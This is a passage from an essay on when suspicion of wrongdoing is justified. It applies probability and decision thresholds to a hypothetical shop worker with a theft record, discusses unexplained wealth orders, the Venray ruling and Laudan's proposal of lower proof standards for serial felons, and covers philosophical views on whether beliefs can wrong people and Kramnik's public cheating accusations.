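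*National Crime Agency v Baker* (2023), by the barristers' chambers 36 Group, adds that the agency had not properly investigated obvious lines of enquiry. The court also held that owning property through complicated offshore companies or trusts is not by itself a reason to believe that someone has done wrong. The agency had no good reason to think that this suspicious-looking arrangement was rarer among honest owners of such houses than among dishonest ones, since rich people often use offshore companies for privacy or tax reasons.

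The law firm CMS argued in *Latest UWO judgment shows that the checks and balances built into the process work* that the ruling did not expose a fault in the law. Agencies can get an order on fairly weak grounds without the owner present, so it matters that the owner can challenge it afterwards. But the challenge was expensive. Clancy (2020), in *Proving the Dough*, cites a newspaper report of a £1.5 million legal bill that made the authorities rethink their use of the orders. In 2022, Parliament reduced the agencies' risk of having to pay such costs.

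*Baker* doesn't require an agency to investigate everything before applying for an order. In the recent case *National Crime Agency v GKC (No 1)*, the High Court refused to discharge an order and gave agencies broad discretion over their enquiries beforehand. Price and Jenkins point out that agencies often have to work quickly, before the owner can sell the property.

### Should the owner have to explain?

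The best argument for shifting the burden to the owner is that the owner knows where the wealth came from. Someone who inherited a house can usually prove it with a few documents, whereas an investigator might have to search records in several countries. Without such a rule, the people who hide their money best would be the least likely to be caught.

One objection to asking for an explanation is that some honest owners can't give one. They may have lost the papers, been paid in cash or depended on a relative who has since died. Meanwhile the court may freeze their property and the case may become public. In *National Crime Agency v GKC (No 2)*, a second judgment in the same case, Fordham (2026) considered how an owner's right to privacy fits with the principle that courts should sit in public.

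A presumption also gives silence a fixed legal effect, although the value of silence as evidence varies. If the odds that the shop worker stole are 8 to 19, silence would have to be about 2.4 times as likely from a thief as from an innocent person to make theft more likely than not, and about 21 times as likely to raise the probability of theft to 90%.

Silence in response to a court order may well be strong evidence. The owner could lose a house, has time to consult a lawyer, and generally can't be prosecuted on the basis of the answer. Few of the honest reasons for refusing to answer a colleague would apply under those conditions. So it seems reasonable to require an explanation for large unexplained fortunes and to count an unexcused refusal against the owner. Treating an incomplete answer the same way would be much less reasonable. *Holland* has the better rule here, since it requires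 investigators to check what the owner says.

Some countries also have *illicit enrichment* laws, which make it a crime for public officials to have wealth they can't reasonably explain. The United Nations Convention against Corruption calls on its members to consider creating this offence. These laws are easier to defend if officials have to declare their assets when they take office, because the declaration provides a reliable baseline. But a mistake can put an honest person in prison, so a conviction should require more evidence beyond the unexplained gain than a civil claim for a house does.

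### Answers that come before the evidence

An explanation is more convincing if it correctly predicts something that the person giving it didn't know anyone would find. Mortera and Thompson (2025) work out how much more convincing in *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations*, using a hypothetical murder that closely follows a real case in California.

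A police officer sees a man running from a park where someone has just stabbed a drug dealer. The man has the victim's blood on his clothes, a local resident saw nobody else nearby, and he refuses to answer questions. His lawyer says he only witnessed the stabbing and the victim stumbled against him. Mortera and Thompson start from a 50% probability of guilt and assume the following chances.

| Evidence | Chance if he is the killer | Chance if he is a witness | Probability of guilt so far |
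|---|---|---|---|
| Running near the scene | 99% | 80% | 55% |
| Victim's blood on his clothes | 90% | 80% | 58% |
| Nobody else seen | 90% | 10% | 93% |
| Refuses to answer police | 90% | 30% | 97% |

The man then says the killer was "a huge Samoan guy". Pacific Islanders make up about 1% of the city's population. A DNA test shows that some blood at the scene came from an unknown person, whose profile is about 300 times as likely in a Samoan as in someone from the other groups considered.

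The probability that the man is guilty drops to 36% if he didn't know about the DNA result when he described the killer, but is over 90% if he did. The blood evidence is the same in both cases, but a guilty man would be more likely to tell this story if he knew the result. Mortera and Thompson assume that a killer inventing a culprit would choose a Samoan only 5% of the time, but would certainly do so after reading a report that pointed to one.

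The 5% is a guess. They considered 1%, which would reduce the 36% to about 10%, but thought that a stereotype of Samoan men as big and tough would make the lie more common. The 36% also depends on the weight they give to silence, and would be about 16% if witnesses refused to talk to the police as often as killers did.

The same reasoning applies to the car. Suppose the worker says, before anyone has checked anything, that an aunt died in March and a particular law firm handled her will. The firm then confirms a payment of $12,000. If a thief would have only a 1 in 20 chance of giving an account that passed this check, the probability of theft falls from 30% to about 2%. Suppose instead that the colleague first mentions hearing about a payment from the law firm, and the worker then says it was an inheritance. A thief who received the payment for another reason could say the same, so the worker's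 statement adds almost nothing to what the colleague knew.

The prediction must be about something the worker couldn't have arranged. A thief can correctly predict a $12,000 deposit in his own account, because he put it there. For the same reason, the colleague should ask an open question before revealing what they know, and write down the answer before checking it.

The $113,000 in cash that the Hollands claimed to have had almost exactly matched the increase that the government wanted to explain. We would expect a close match if their story was true, but also if they had worked the figure out backwards from what they had bought.

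### The Venray ruling

In 2010 the Dutch Supreme Court considered what judges may do with a late explanation that no evidence contradicts. A man from Venray was accused of stabbing his wife to death. He said nothing for a year and a half. Then, knowing the forensic results, he said he had come home and found her dead, and that criminals he had argued with might have killed her. The court of appeal found this somewhat hard to believe but acquitted him because nothing refuted it.

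The Supreme Court disagreed with that reasoning. It held that judges may also reject a story because it "did not become plausible" or is "not credible", and that some stories are so improbable that judges needn't respond to them. The court didn't define these terms, so Jellema (2019) proposed a meaning for each in terms of probability in *Case comment*.

An improbable story stays improbable unless evidence makes it more likely. If the worker claims to have won the money, the colleague can reasonably want proof, since winnings explain only 19 of the 675 gains in the shop example.

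A story isn't credible if the way the person tells it suggests they are lying. They may have contradicted themselves, left out details they ought to know, or waited until they could fit the story to the evidence. Such a story can still match the facts perfectly. Jellema cites research suggesting that false accounts are sometimes more coherent than true ones, because liars can tailor them. The court of appeal did not count the husband's delay as evidence, but in a probability calculation the timing of a story is evidence, just as a bloodstain is.

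Judges needn't respond to a story if it is obviously false. Jellema's example is a man who said aliens controlling his mind were to blame for the child pornography on his computer. Jellema also warns that people often overestimate how obvious something is, and discover the gaps in their reasoning only when they have to explain it.

He also gives innocent reasons for a vague or changing account. Stress damages memory, and new information can remind an honest person of what happened. A worker who first says the car money came from savings, and later remembers that a brother lent part of it, isn't necessarily lying, and the colleague can ask the brother.

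In the Venray case, the Supreme Court sent the matter to a different court of appeal. The husband then admitted attacking his wife but said someone else had cut her throat. The judges didn't believe him, partly because he had already told contradictory stories, and in 2012 they convicted him of murder.

A false explanation is evidence of guilt but doesn't establish it. If the worker invented the inheritance, the colleague can rule out one innocent explanation and knows that the worker lied about the money. Suppose 30% of guilty workers and 6% of innocent ones would give a false explanation. The lie has a likelihood ratio of 5 and raises the probability of theft from 30% to 68%. But innocent people also lie to hide gambling, affairs and undeclared work. If 15% of innocent workers with a record would lie because they expect the truth to sound bad, the probability rises only to 46%, the same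 as after the refusal.

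## What a given degree of suspicion justifies

If there is a 30% chance that the worker stole, the shop's owner would be careless to ignore the car but wrong to call the police. The right response depends on how much it would harm an innocent worker and how much harm could result from not taking it if the worker is a thief.

Anyone who puts the probability of wrongdoing at 30% already suspects the worker. They still have to decide whether to check quietly, ask, accuse or punish, and each is justified at a different probability.

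### A threshold for each response

Let p be the probability of present wrongdoing, A the cost of acting against an innocent person, and B the cost of failing to act against a guilty one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A, and holding back has an expected cost of p × B. Acting is better when the second is larger, which means when

p > A / (A + B).

Suppose counting the till after the worker's shifts for a month wastes $200 of staff time if the worker is honest. If the worker is stealing, not counting costs the owner $2,000 more than counting would. Counting is then worthwhile if the probability that the worker is stealing is above a threshold of 200/2,200, or about 9%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so the table omits dollar amounts. All the costs are assumptions.

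| Response | Harm if the worker is innocent | Harm of holding back if the worker is stealing | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the till for a month | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Ask privately about the car | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| Accuse the worker of theft | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Dismiss the worker | 19 | 1 | 95% |

At a 30% chance of theft, the owner should count the till, has a fair case for asking the worker about it, and should not accuse or dismiss anyone. The answer about asking could easily change if the harms were slightly different, but the others are more robust. An accusation would make sense only if failing to accuse a thief did more than 2.3 times as much harm as accusing an innocent worker. Counting would be a mistake only if a needless count did more than 43% as much harm as a missed theft.

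In this table, failing to accuse a thief does little harm because the owner can stop the theft in other ways. If the month's counts show a shortage, the probability of theft rises to the 75% calculated earlier, which is still too low for an accusation. A second month with a shortage would raise it to 95% if the two results were independent. They probably aren't, since an honest cashier who is bad at giving change will come up short again, so the owner should also look for another kind of evidence. It makes sense to count before asking about the car, because the question would warn a thief to stop for a while.

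The owner also has to count harm to other people, since a false accusation mostly hurts the worker. An owner who weighed only the $1,000 it takes to replace a cashier against $2,000 in thefts would set the threshold for dismissal at a 33% probability of theft. The worker's record makes theft more probable, but it also raises the true threshold, because someone with a theft conviction who loses a job over a second alleged theft may not find another.

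### What police and courts require

The law also requires more certainty for more serious steps. American police need reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly and probable cause to make an arrest. In most civil cases, the claimant must show that the claim is more likely true than not. Some civil claims, including claims of fraud, need clear and convincing evidence, which Laudan (2018), in *Different Strokes for Different Folks*, puts at around 70%. A criminal conviction needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, which lawyers who use numbers often put at 90% or more, though courts generally avoid numbers.

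But courts also care about the kind of evidence behind the probability. In *Beck v. Ohio* (1964), Cleveland police arrested a man they knew by sight and by his gambling record, then searched him and found illegal lottery slips in his sock. The US Supreme Court overturned his conviction. It accepted that his record was relevant, but held that if a record and a familiar face were enough, police could arrest anyone with a record at will. In *United States v. Sandoval* (1994), a federal appeals court held that a criminal record alone does not justify even a brief stop.

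The police code for stop and search in England and Wales is stricter and generally forbids officers to use a known conviction as a reason for a search, even in combination with other reasons. This excludes some useful information, but the shop example shows why a court would want limits. If police could search all 10,000 workers with a theft conviction, they would find 500 thieves and intrude on 9,500 honest people, and they could do the same again the next year.

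A high probability of guilt isn't always enough to justify punishment. Suppose 10,000 people are watching a show and only one paid. Any given spectator is then 99.99% likely to be a gatecrasher, but few people would convict one on that basis. One explanation is that the attendance figures would be the same whether or not this spectator had paid. A witness who saw the spectator climb the fence is better evidence, because the witness probably wouldn't have said that about someone who had bought a ticket.

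A worker's three-year-old theft conviction is limited as evidence of a new theft, because it would exist whether or not the worker stole anything this year. Shortages that follow the worker's shifts are stronger evidence, since they would probably not occur if the worker were honest. An owner can reasonably rely on the conviction when deciding whether to count the till, because the count will produce evidence about this worker. The owner should have that evidence before dismissing anyone.

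### When may a jury hear about a record?

Juries usually have less freedom than the shop's owner to consider a person's record. Rule 404 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence bars prosecutors from using a defendant's other crimes to argue that he has a criminal character and so probably committed this crime too. They can use the same crimes for another purpose, such as proving a motive, a plan or the culprit's identity. The ban also has exceptions, including one for sexual assault cases.

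In *Michelson v. United States* (1948), the US Supreme Court explained that American courts exclude character evidence because it tends to weigh too much with juries, not because a record is irrelevant. Di Bello and O’Neil, in *Profile Evidence*, agree that a previous burglary can raise the probability of guilt, sometimes substantially, when the statistical link is reliable. They note that courts normally presume in favor of admitting evidence with that effect.

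Most states still let prosecutors use old convictions to attack the honesty of defendants who testify. *Reforming Prior Conviction Impeachment* (2023), a report from the American defense lawyers' association NACDL, lists three exceptions. Montana forbids the practice for all witnesses, and Kansas and Hawaii generally forbid it for defendants.

English courts have been more willing to admit a record since the Criminal Justice Act 2003. Redmayne had argued shortly before that the reoffending statistics undermined the usual reasons for keeping it out. In *R v Hanson* (2005), the Court of Appeal told judges to ask three questions when prosecutors want to use earlier convictions to show a tendency to offend:

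- Do the convictions show a tendency to commit offences of the kind charged?
- Does that tendency make it more likely that the defendant committed this offence?
- Would it be unjust to rely on the convictions, or would admitting them make the trial unfair?

The court set no minimum number of convictions, but said a single one will often not show a tendency unless it involved unusual behavior or had some other distinctive link to the charge. It also warned prosecutors against using a record to strengthen a weak case. Hanson was accused of stealing from living quarters above a pub. The court thought his convictions for burglary and for theft from homes showed a relevant tendency, but that his convictions for handling stolen goods and taking vehicles did not by themselves.

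On this approach, a judge might well exclude the shop worker's one conviction from a trial, even though it multiplies the odds of theft by about 10. The judge would have a much better reason to admit it if the worker had taken money from the earlier till by an unusual method, such as processing refunds for nonexistent customers, and the new shortages showed the same pattern. Asking the same questions is a good way for an owner to avoid treating every kind of dishonesty as evidence of every other kind.

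### Laudan's lower standard for serial offenders

If the right threshold depends on how harmful mistakes are, it might be lower for someone who is likely to offend again. Laudan makes this argument about criminal trials, mostly using data on violent crime. He proposes letting juries convict *serial felons*, people with a long history of serious crime, on clear and convincing evidence, while still requiring proof beyond a reasonable doubt for everyone else.

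His formula is equivalent to the one for the till. He estimates that a serial felon whom a jury wrongly acquits will commit about 1.2 serious crimes in the three years he would otherwise have spent in prison. He counts the harm of a false conviction as 2.2, made up of 1 for the innocent person in prison and 1.2 for the crimes of the real culprit, who is still free. The threshold is

2.2 / (2.2 + 1.2) ≈ 65%.

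Laudan estimates that first-time offenders reoffend about a third as often, so he replaces the 1.2 for a false acquittal with 0.4. That gives 2.2/2.6, or 85%, which he considers close enough to proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

Laudan uses the record once to estimate the probability of guilt and again to estimate the harm of a wrong acquittal. These are different quantities, so he isn't accidentally counting the record twice. His logic is sound if the harms are estimated correctly.

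The problem is that Laudan counts several years of wrongful imprisonment as no worse than one violent crime. If it is as bad as five violent crimes, the threshold for serial felons rises from 65% to 84%. If it is as bad as ten, the threshold rises to 90%.

Laudan also seems wrong to count the real culprit's crimes as a harm of false conviction. When a jury correctly acquits an innocent person, the real culprit stays free unless the police reopen the case and find him. If they never do, a false conviction adds only the harm to the innocent prisoner. The threshold for conviction is then 1/(1 + 1.2), or about 45%, so juries should convict some people who are more likely innocent than guilty. Laudan accepts that a false conviction is worse than a false acquittal, so he would presumably reject that result, but he can avoid it only by giving the prisoner's suffering more weight.

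The proposal would have little effect on the shop worker in any case. Laudan groups people who have only one earlier offence with those who have none, and says that in most studies police rearrest this group about a third as often as serial felons. Theft also usually does less harm than violence. If each theft did a fifth of the harm of a violent crime, his formula would give a threshold of 84% even for a serial thief.

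#### Two replies

The economist Roger Koppl accepts the decision theory but not the proposal. In *Comment on Laudan* (2018), he points out that jurors who hear about the lower standard will know that the defendant is a serial felon, so they will start with a higher probability of guilt and also need less certainty to convict. The table shows how strong the rest of the evidence has to be, expressed as a likelihood ratio.

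| Jury's starting probability of guilt | Ratio needed for a 70% standard | Ratio needed for a 90% standard |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21 | 81 |
| 50% | 2.3 | 9 |
| 70% | 1 | 3.9 |
| 80% | 0.58 | 2.25 |

A ratio below 1 means that the evidence favors the defendant, so a jury that started out 80% sure of guilt could convict someone even if the trial evidence, on balance, pointed to innocence.

Koppl's arithmetic is right, but a jury should rarely start as high as 80%. The shop worker's record gives a starting probability of about 5%, and the rest of the evidence would need a likelihood ratio of 44 to raise that to 70%. Jurors could start at 80% if they assumed that the police had good reasons to charge the defendant, but they would then count those reasons a second time when they heard them as evidence at the trial.

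Koppl's more worrying point is that if past felons become easier to convict, police have more reason to blame them for unsolved crimes. More innocent people with records would then go on trial, and a standard that looked right for the old mix of defendants would convict too many of the new ones. Koppl also thinks Laudan underestimates how often juries make mistakes. He cites an experiment in which a second jury sat through 28 real British trials and disagreed with the real jury in seven of them. One jury must have been wrong each time, so the average error rate for the two was at least 12.5%.

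The law professor Keith Findley doubts that anyone can do this calculation. In *Reducing Error in the Criminal Justice System* (2018), he argues that Laudan's error rates are little more than guesses, because most criminal cases have no independent test of who is guilty. Findley sees reasonable doubt as a statement of how sure people ought to be before the state takes away someone's liberty, not as a number to adjust. But choosing a standard still trades one kind of mistake for another, even if nobody specifies the ratio. His objection is therefore a stronger argument against precise thresholds than against considering the harm each kind of mistake does.

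Under Laudan's argument, courts would also convict people partly to prevent what they might do next. Jellema (2025) writes in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* that the right standard of proof is unsettled in various legal systems even for openly preventive sanctions.

### Convicting people on the odds they have beaten

Laudan treats a false conviction as equally bad whoever suffers it. Levanon (2019), in *‘Bad character’, tragic errors and deep ignorance*, gives a reason to think it is worse for someone who has reformed. In one case, a woman with a long record is likely to offend again but resists, which may take great effort. A jury then convicts her of a crime she didn't commit because people with her record usually offend again. The jury has used the tendency she overcame as evidence against her. Levanon compares this to a Greek tragedy and considers it particularly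 unfair.

The earlier calculations leave out how an accusation affects innocent people. Of the 675 workers with a record and an unexplained gain, 475 are not stealing. Some of them have worked hard to stay honest, and if they were accused, they would conclude that their effort had made no difference.

The argument assumes that the defendant was likely to reoffend, which is true of many convicted thieves in their first year but not of the shop worker, who had only about a 5% chance of stealing on this scale. Most people like the worker stay honest, so a false accusation would be unfair mainly because it ignored the odds in the worker's favor.

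One can also put the objection into Laudan's formula by giving extra weight to the false conviction of a reformed person. That conviction would have to be three times as bad as a first-time defendant's to raise the threshold for serial felons from 65% back to 85%. It may be worse, but three times seems like a lot, since both people lose the same number of years in prison.

Levanon thinks nobody knows, or probably can know, how often such evidence leads juries to convict the wrong person. She therefore applies the *maximin* rule, which says to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and concludes that courts should exclude the record. This very cautious rule ignores how likely the worst outcome is, and someone who thought the worst outcome was a guilty person going free to kill would use it to reach a different conclusion. We also have rough figures for the risks in the shop.

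Her argument is therefore a good reason not to punish anyone based on a record, but it doesn't rule out counting the till. A count gives a reformed worker a chance to be cleared by evidence rather than probability.

### Can a suspicion wrong someone?

Some philosophers think a belief can wrong a person even if nobody acts on it. In their best-known example, from Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder, a recovering alcoholic who has been sober for eight months goes to a reception and doesn't drink. Another guest spills wine on the alcoholic's sleeve. At home, the spouse smells the wine and believes the drinking has started again.

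Basu and Schroeder claim that the spouse's belief is itself a wrong, apart from anything the spouse does before or after forming it. Saint-Croix (2022) describes their view in *Rumination and Wronging* before disagreeing with it. Basu and Schroeder hold that the spouse needs more evidence than usual because so much is at stake for the relationship, and that a belief that wrongs someone always lacks enough evidence. They would advise the colleague in the shop to require strong evidence before believing that the worker is a thief.

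That advice is easy to follow at 30%, when nobody should believe the person is guilty anyway, but what it implies about the 30% itself is less clear. Enoch and Spectre's *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* describes an alcoholic's spouse who goes from 10% to 80% confident of the worst without quite believing it. The alcoholic would feel almost as hurt by this as by outright belief, but a higher bar for belief doesn't forbid a change in probability that fits the evidence.

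However, 80% may not fit the evidence. To move from 10% to 80%, the spouse would have to think the smell 36 times as likely after a drink as after a sober evening among people holding glasses of wine. A likelihood ratio of 5 seems more reasonable and would give 36%. Part of the hurt may come from the spouse's overreaction to the evidence.

A more demanding view is that people sometimes owe it to each other to believe well of them against the evidence. Enoch and Spectre think doing so would be close to incoherent, since the spouse would have to think, "The evidence shows a relapse, but I refuse to believe it." They also doubt that people want this. A friend under suspicion usually hopes we will look hard at the evidence and see that he is innocent.

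They conclude that beliefs themselves don't wrong anyone, but the conduct around them can. The spouse may have a duty to listen to the alcoholic's explanation or look for more evidence. For the colleague, this means being as suspicious as the evidence warrants, but asking and checking before treating the suspicion as settled.

#### Listening to the worker

Marušić and White (2018), in *How Can Beliefs Wrong?*, look instead at how we respond to what people tell us. Suppose your partner has betrayed your trust and promises not to do it again. You could believe your partner, or you could work out that someone with that history has a 60% chance of keeping the promise. Even if the prediction is accurate, it treats your partner's words as data and not as something said to you. Marušić and White think we can wrong people by refusing, in this way, to reason with them.

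They don't think every mistaken belief wrongs the person it is about. In one of their examples, a snob called Alfred decides that Betty's Rolex must be fake because he thinks someone like her couldn't afford a real one. His contempt may well be wrong, but they doubt that his belief about the watch wrongs her. The case of the car is similar. On their view, the colleague might draw a false conclusion from the car without wronging the worker, but would wrong the worker by refusing to take an explanation seriously.

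Marušić and White allow that there can be special reasons not to take people at their word, and a conviction for dishonesty is presumably one. In the shop example, an unsupported claim about a loan even raised the probability of theft to 44%. The colleague can take this into account and still respect the worker by telling them what the doubt is and asking to see the loan agreement.

Saint-Croix argues that the wrong lies in dwelling on a suspicion. The spouse does nothing wrong by having the thought and dismissing it, but it may be wrong to brood on it all evening or look for ways to confirm it. This is useful advice for the colleague too, because once the owner has agreed to count the till, thinking about the car again produces no new evidence and may make theft seem more likely than it is.

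#### A duty to forget

Basu (2022) has since argued in *The Importance of Forgetting* that we sometimes have a duty to forget, because people can't become someone new if everyone keeps holding them to who they were. She distinguishes erasing a memory completely, letting it fade into the background, and *siloing* it, which means keeping it away from decisions where it doesn't belong.

Basu's examples include the early juvenile courts, which destroyed children's records so that they could begin adulthood with a clean slate. She also discusses Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard whose name still brought up newspaper notices about an old debt when people searched for it. In 2014 a European court ruled that the notices could stay online but that Google had to remove its links to them. Basu accepts that more important considerations, such as the public's interest in learning about misconduct, can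 override the duty.

Forgetting a record that is still informative leads an owner to underestimate the risk of theft. If the owner forgot the worker's three-year-old conviction, they would put the probability of theft at 4% instead of 30%, and 4% is below the 9% threshold for counting the till. After ten years without an offence, the risk of a new conviction in the old New Jersey data was about a third of one percent a year, so an owner would lose very little by forgetting. The duty to forget is therefore easiest to accept for the oldest records.

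Whether someone should keep a conviction in mind also depends on their role. The owner has to protect the till, but a colleague with no responsibility for money has little use for the information and could reasonably put it out of mind. The owner can also benefit from limiting who knows, since the person who counts the till doesn't need to know which worker has a record and will probably count more fairly without knowing.

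Enoch and Spectre seem to be right on the main dispute. If the colleague has weighed the evidence fairly and arrived at 30%, it is hard to see how the worker could be owed a different estimate. The worker can still expect the colleague to keep that estimate private, not look for reasons to raise it, and stay open to an explanation.

### Kramnik's public accusations

A suspicion does far more harm when someone publishes it. After his insinuations about Nakamura in 2023, Kramnik raised similar suspicions about the online results of many other chess players. One was David Navara, a Czech grandmaster with no known record of cheating. In 2025 Navara wrote that the accusations had led him to think about suicide.

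Another was Daniel Naroditsky, an American grandmaster and popular teacher, whom Kramnik began to accuse in 2024. Naroditsky denied cheating. In his last broadcast, in October 2025, he said that ever since the accusations, people had assumed the worst whenever he started to do well. He died shortly afterwards, aged 29, though the timing doesn't show that the accusations caused his death.

Later that month, FIDE's president referred Kramnik's statements to the federation's ethics commission, and in November FIDE filed a formal complaint about his treatment of both players. The case ended in the two-year ban mentioned earlier. Kramnik has maintained that he was raising legitimate questions about cheating.

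Even Carlsen, who in FIDE's view had reasonable grounds to suspect Niemann, should have raised his suspicion in confidence, as its 2023 decision said.

Suppose an accuser is as good at spotting cheats as the players in Smerdon's experiment, and names 50 online players who each had a 2% chance of having cheated. The accuser's suspicion raises that chance to about 4%, so the list would contain about two cheats and 48 innocent people. If the accuser reports the names confidentially, the innocent players lose very little, and officials can examine data the accuser doesn't have. If the accuser publishes the list, the innocent players may have to live with the suspicion for years, and most have no way to prove they played honestly.

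### Conditions for justified suspicion

An observer has good reason to suspect present wrongdoing, and to act on the suspicion, to the extent that these conditions hold:

- The gain is real when measured against what the person had or could do before, because otherwise there is nothing to explain.
- The starting probability comes from people with a similar record, a similar number of clean years and a similar opportunity, because headline reoffending rates are far too high for many people.
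- The gain is more likely if the person stole or cheated than if they didn't, because a gain can be very unusual and still be no evidence of either.
- The observer has added up all the innocent explanations, including a share for unknown ones, because together they can outweigh theft even if each is unlikely.
- The record has entered the calculation only once, because it is often also the reason why anyone was looking.
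- The person has had a chance to explain, and someone has checked the answer, because the person usually knows where the gain came from and the observer doesn't.
- The response is no harsher than the probability supports, because the harm to an innocent person grows with each step from a quiet check to a public accusation.
- Any punishment rests on evidence that would probably look different if the person were innocent, because an old record looks the same either way.
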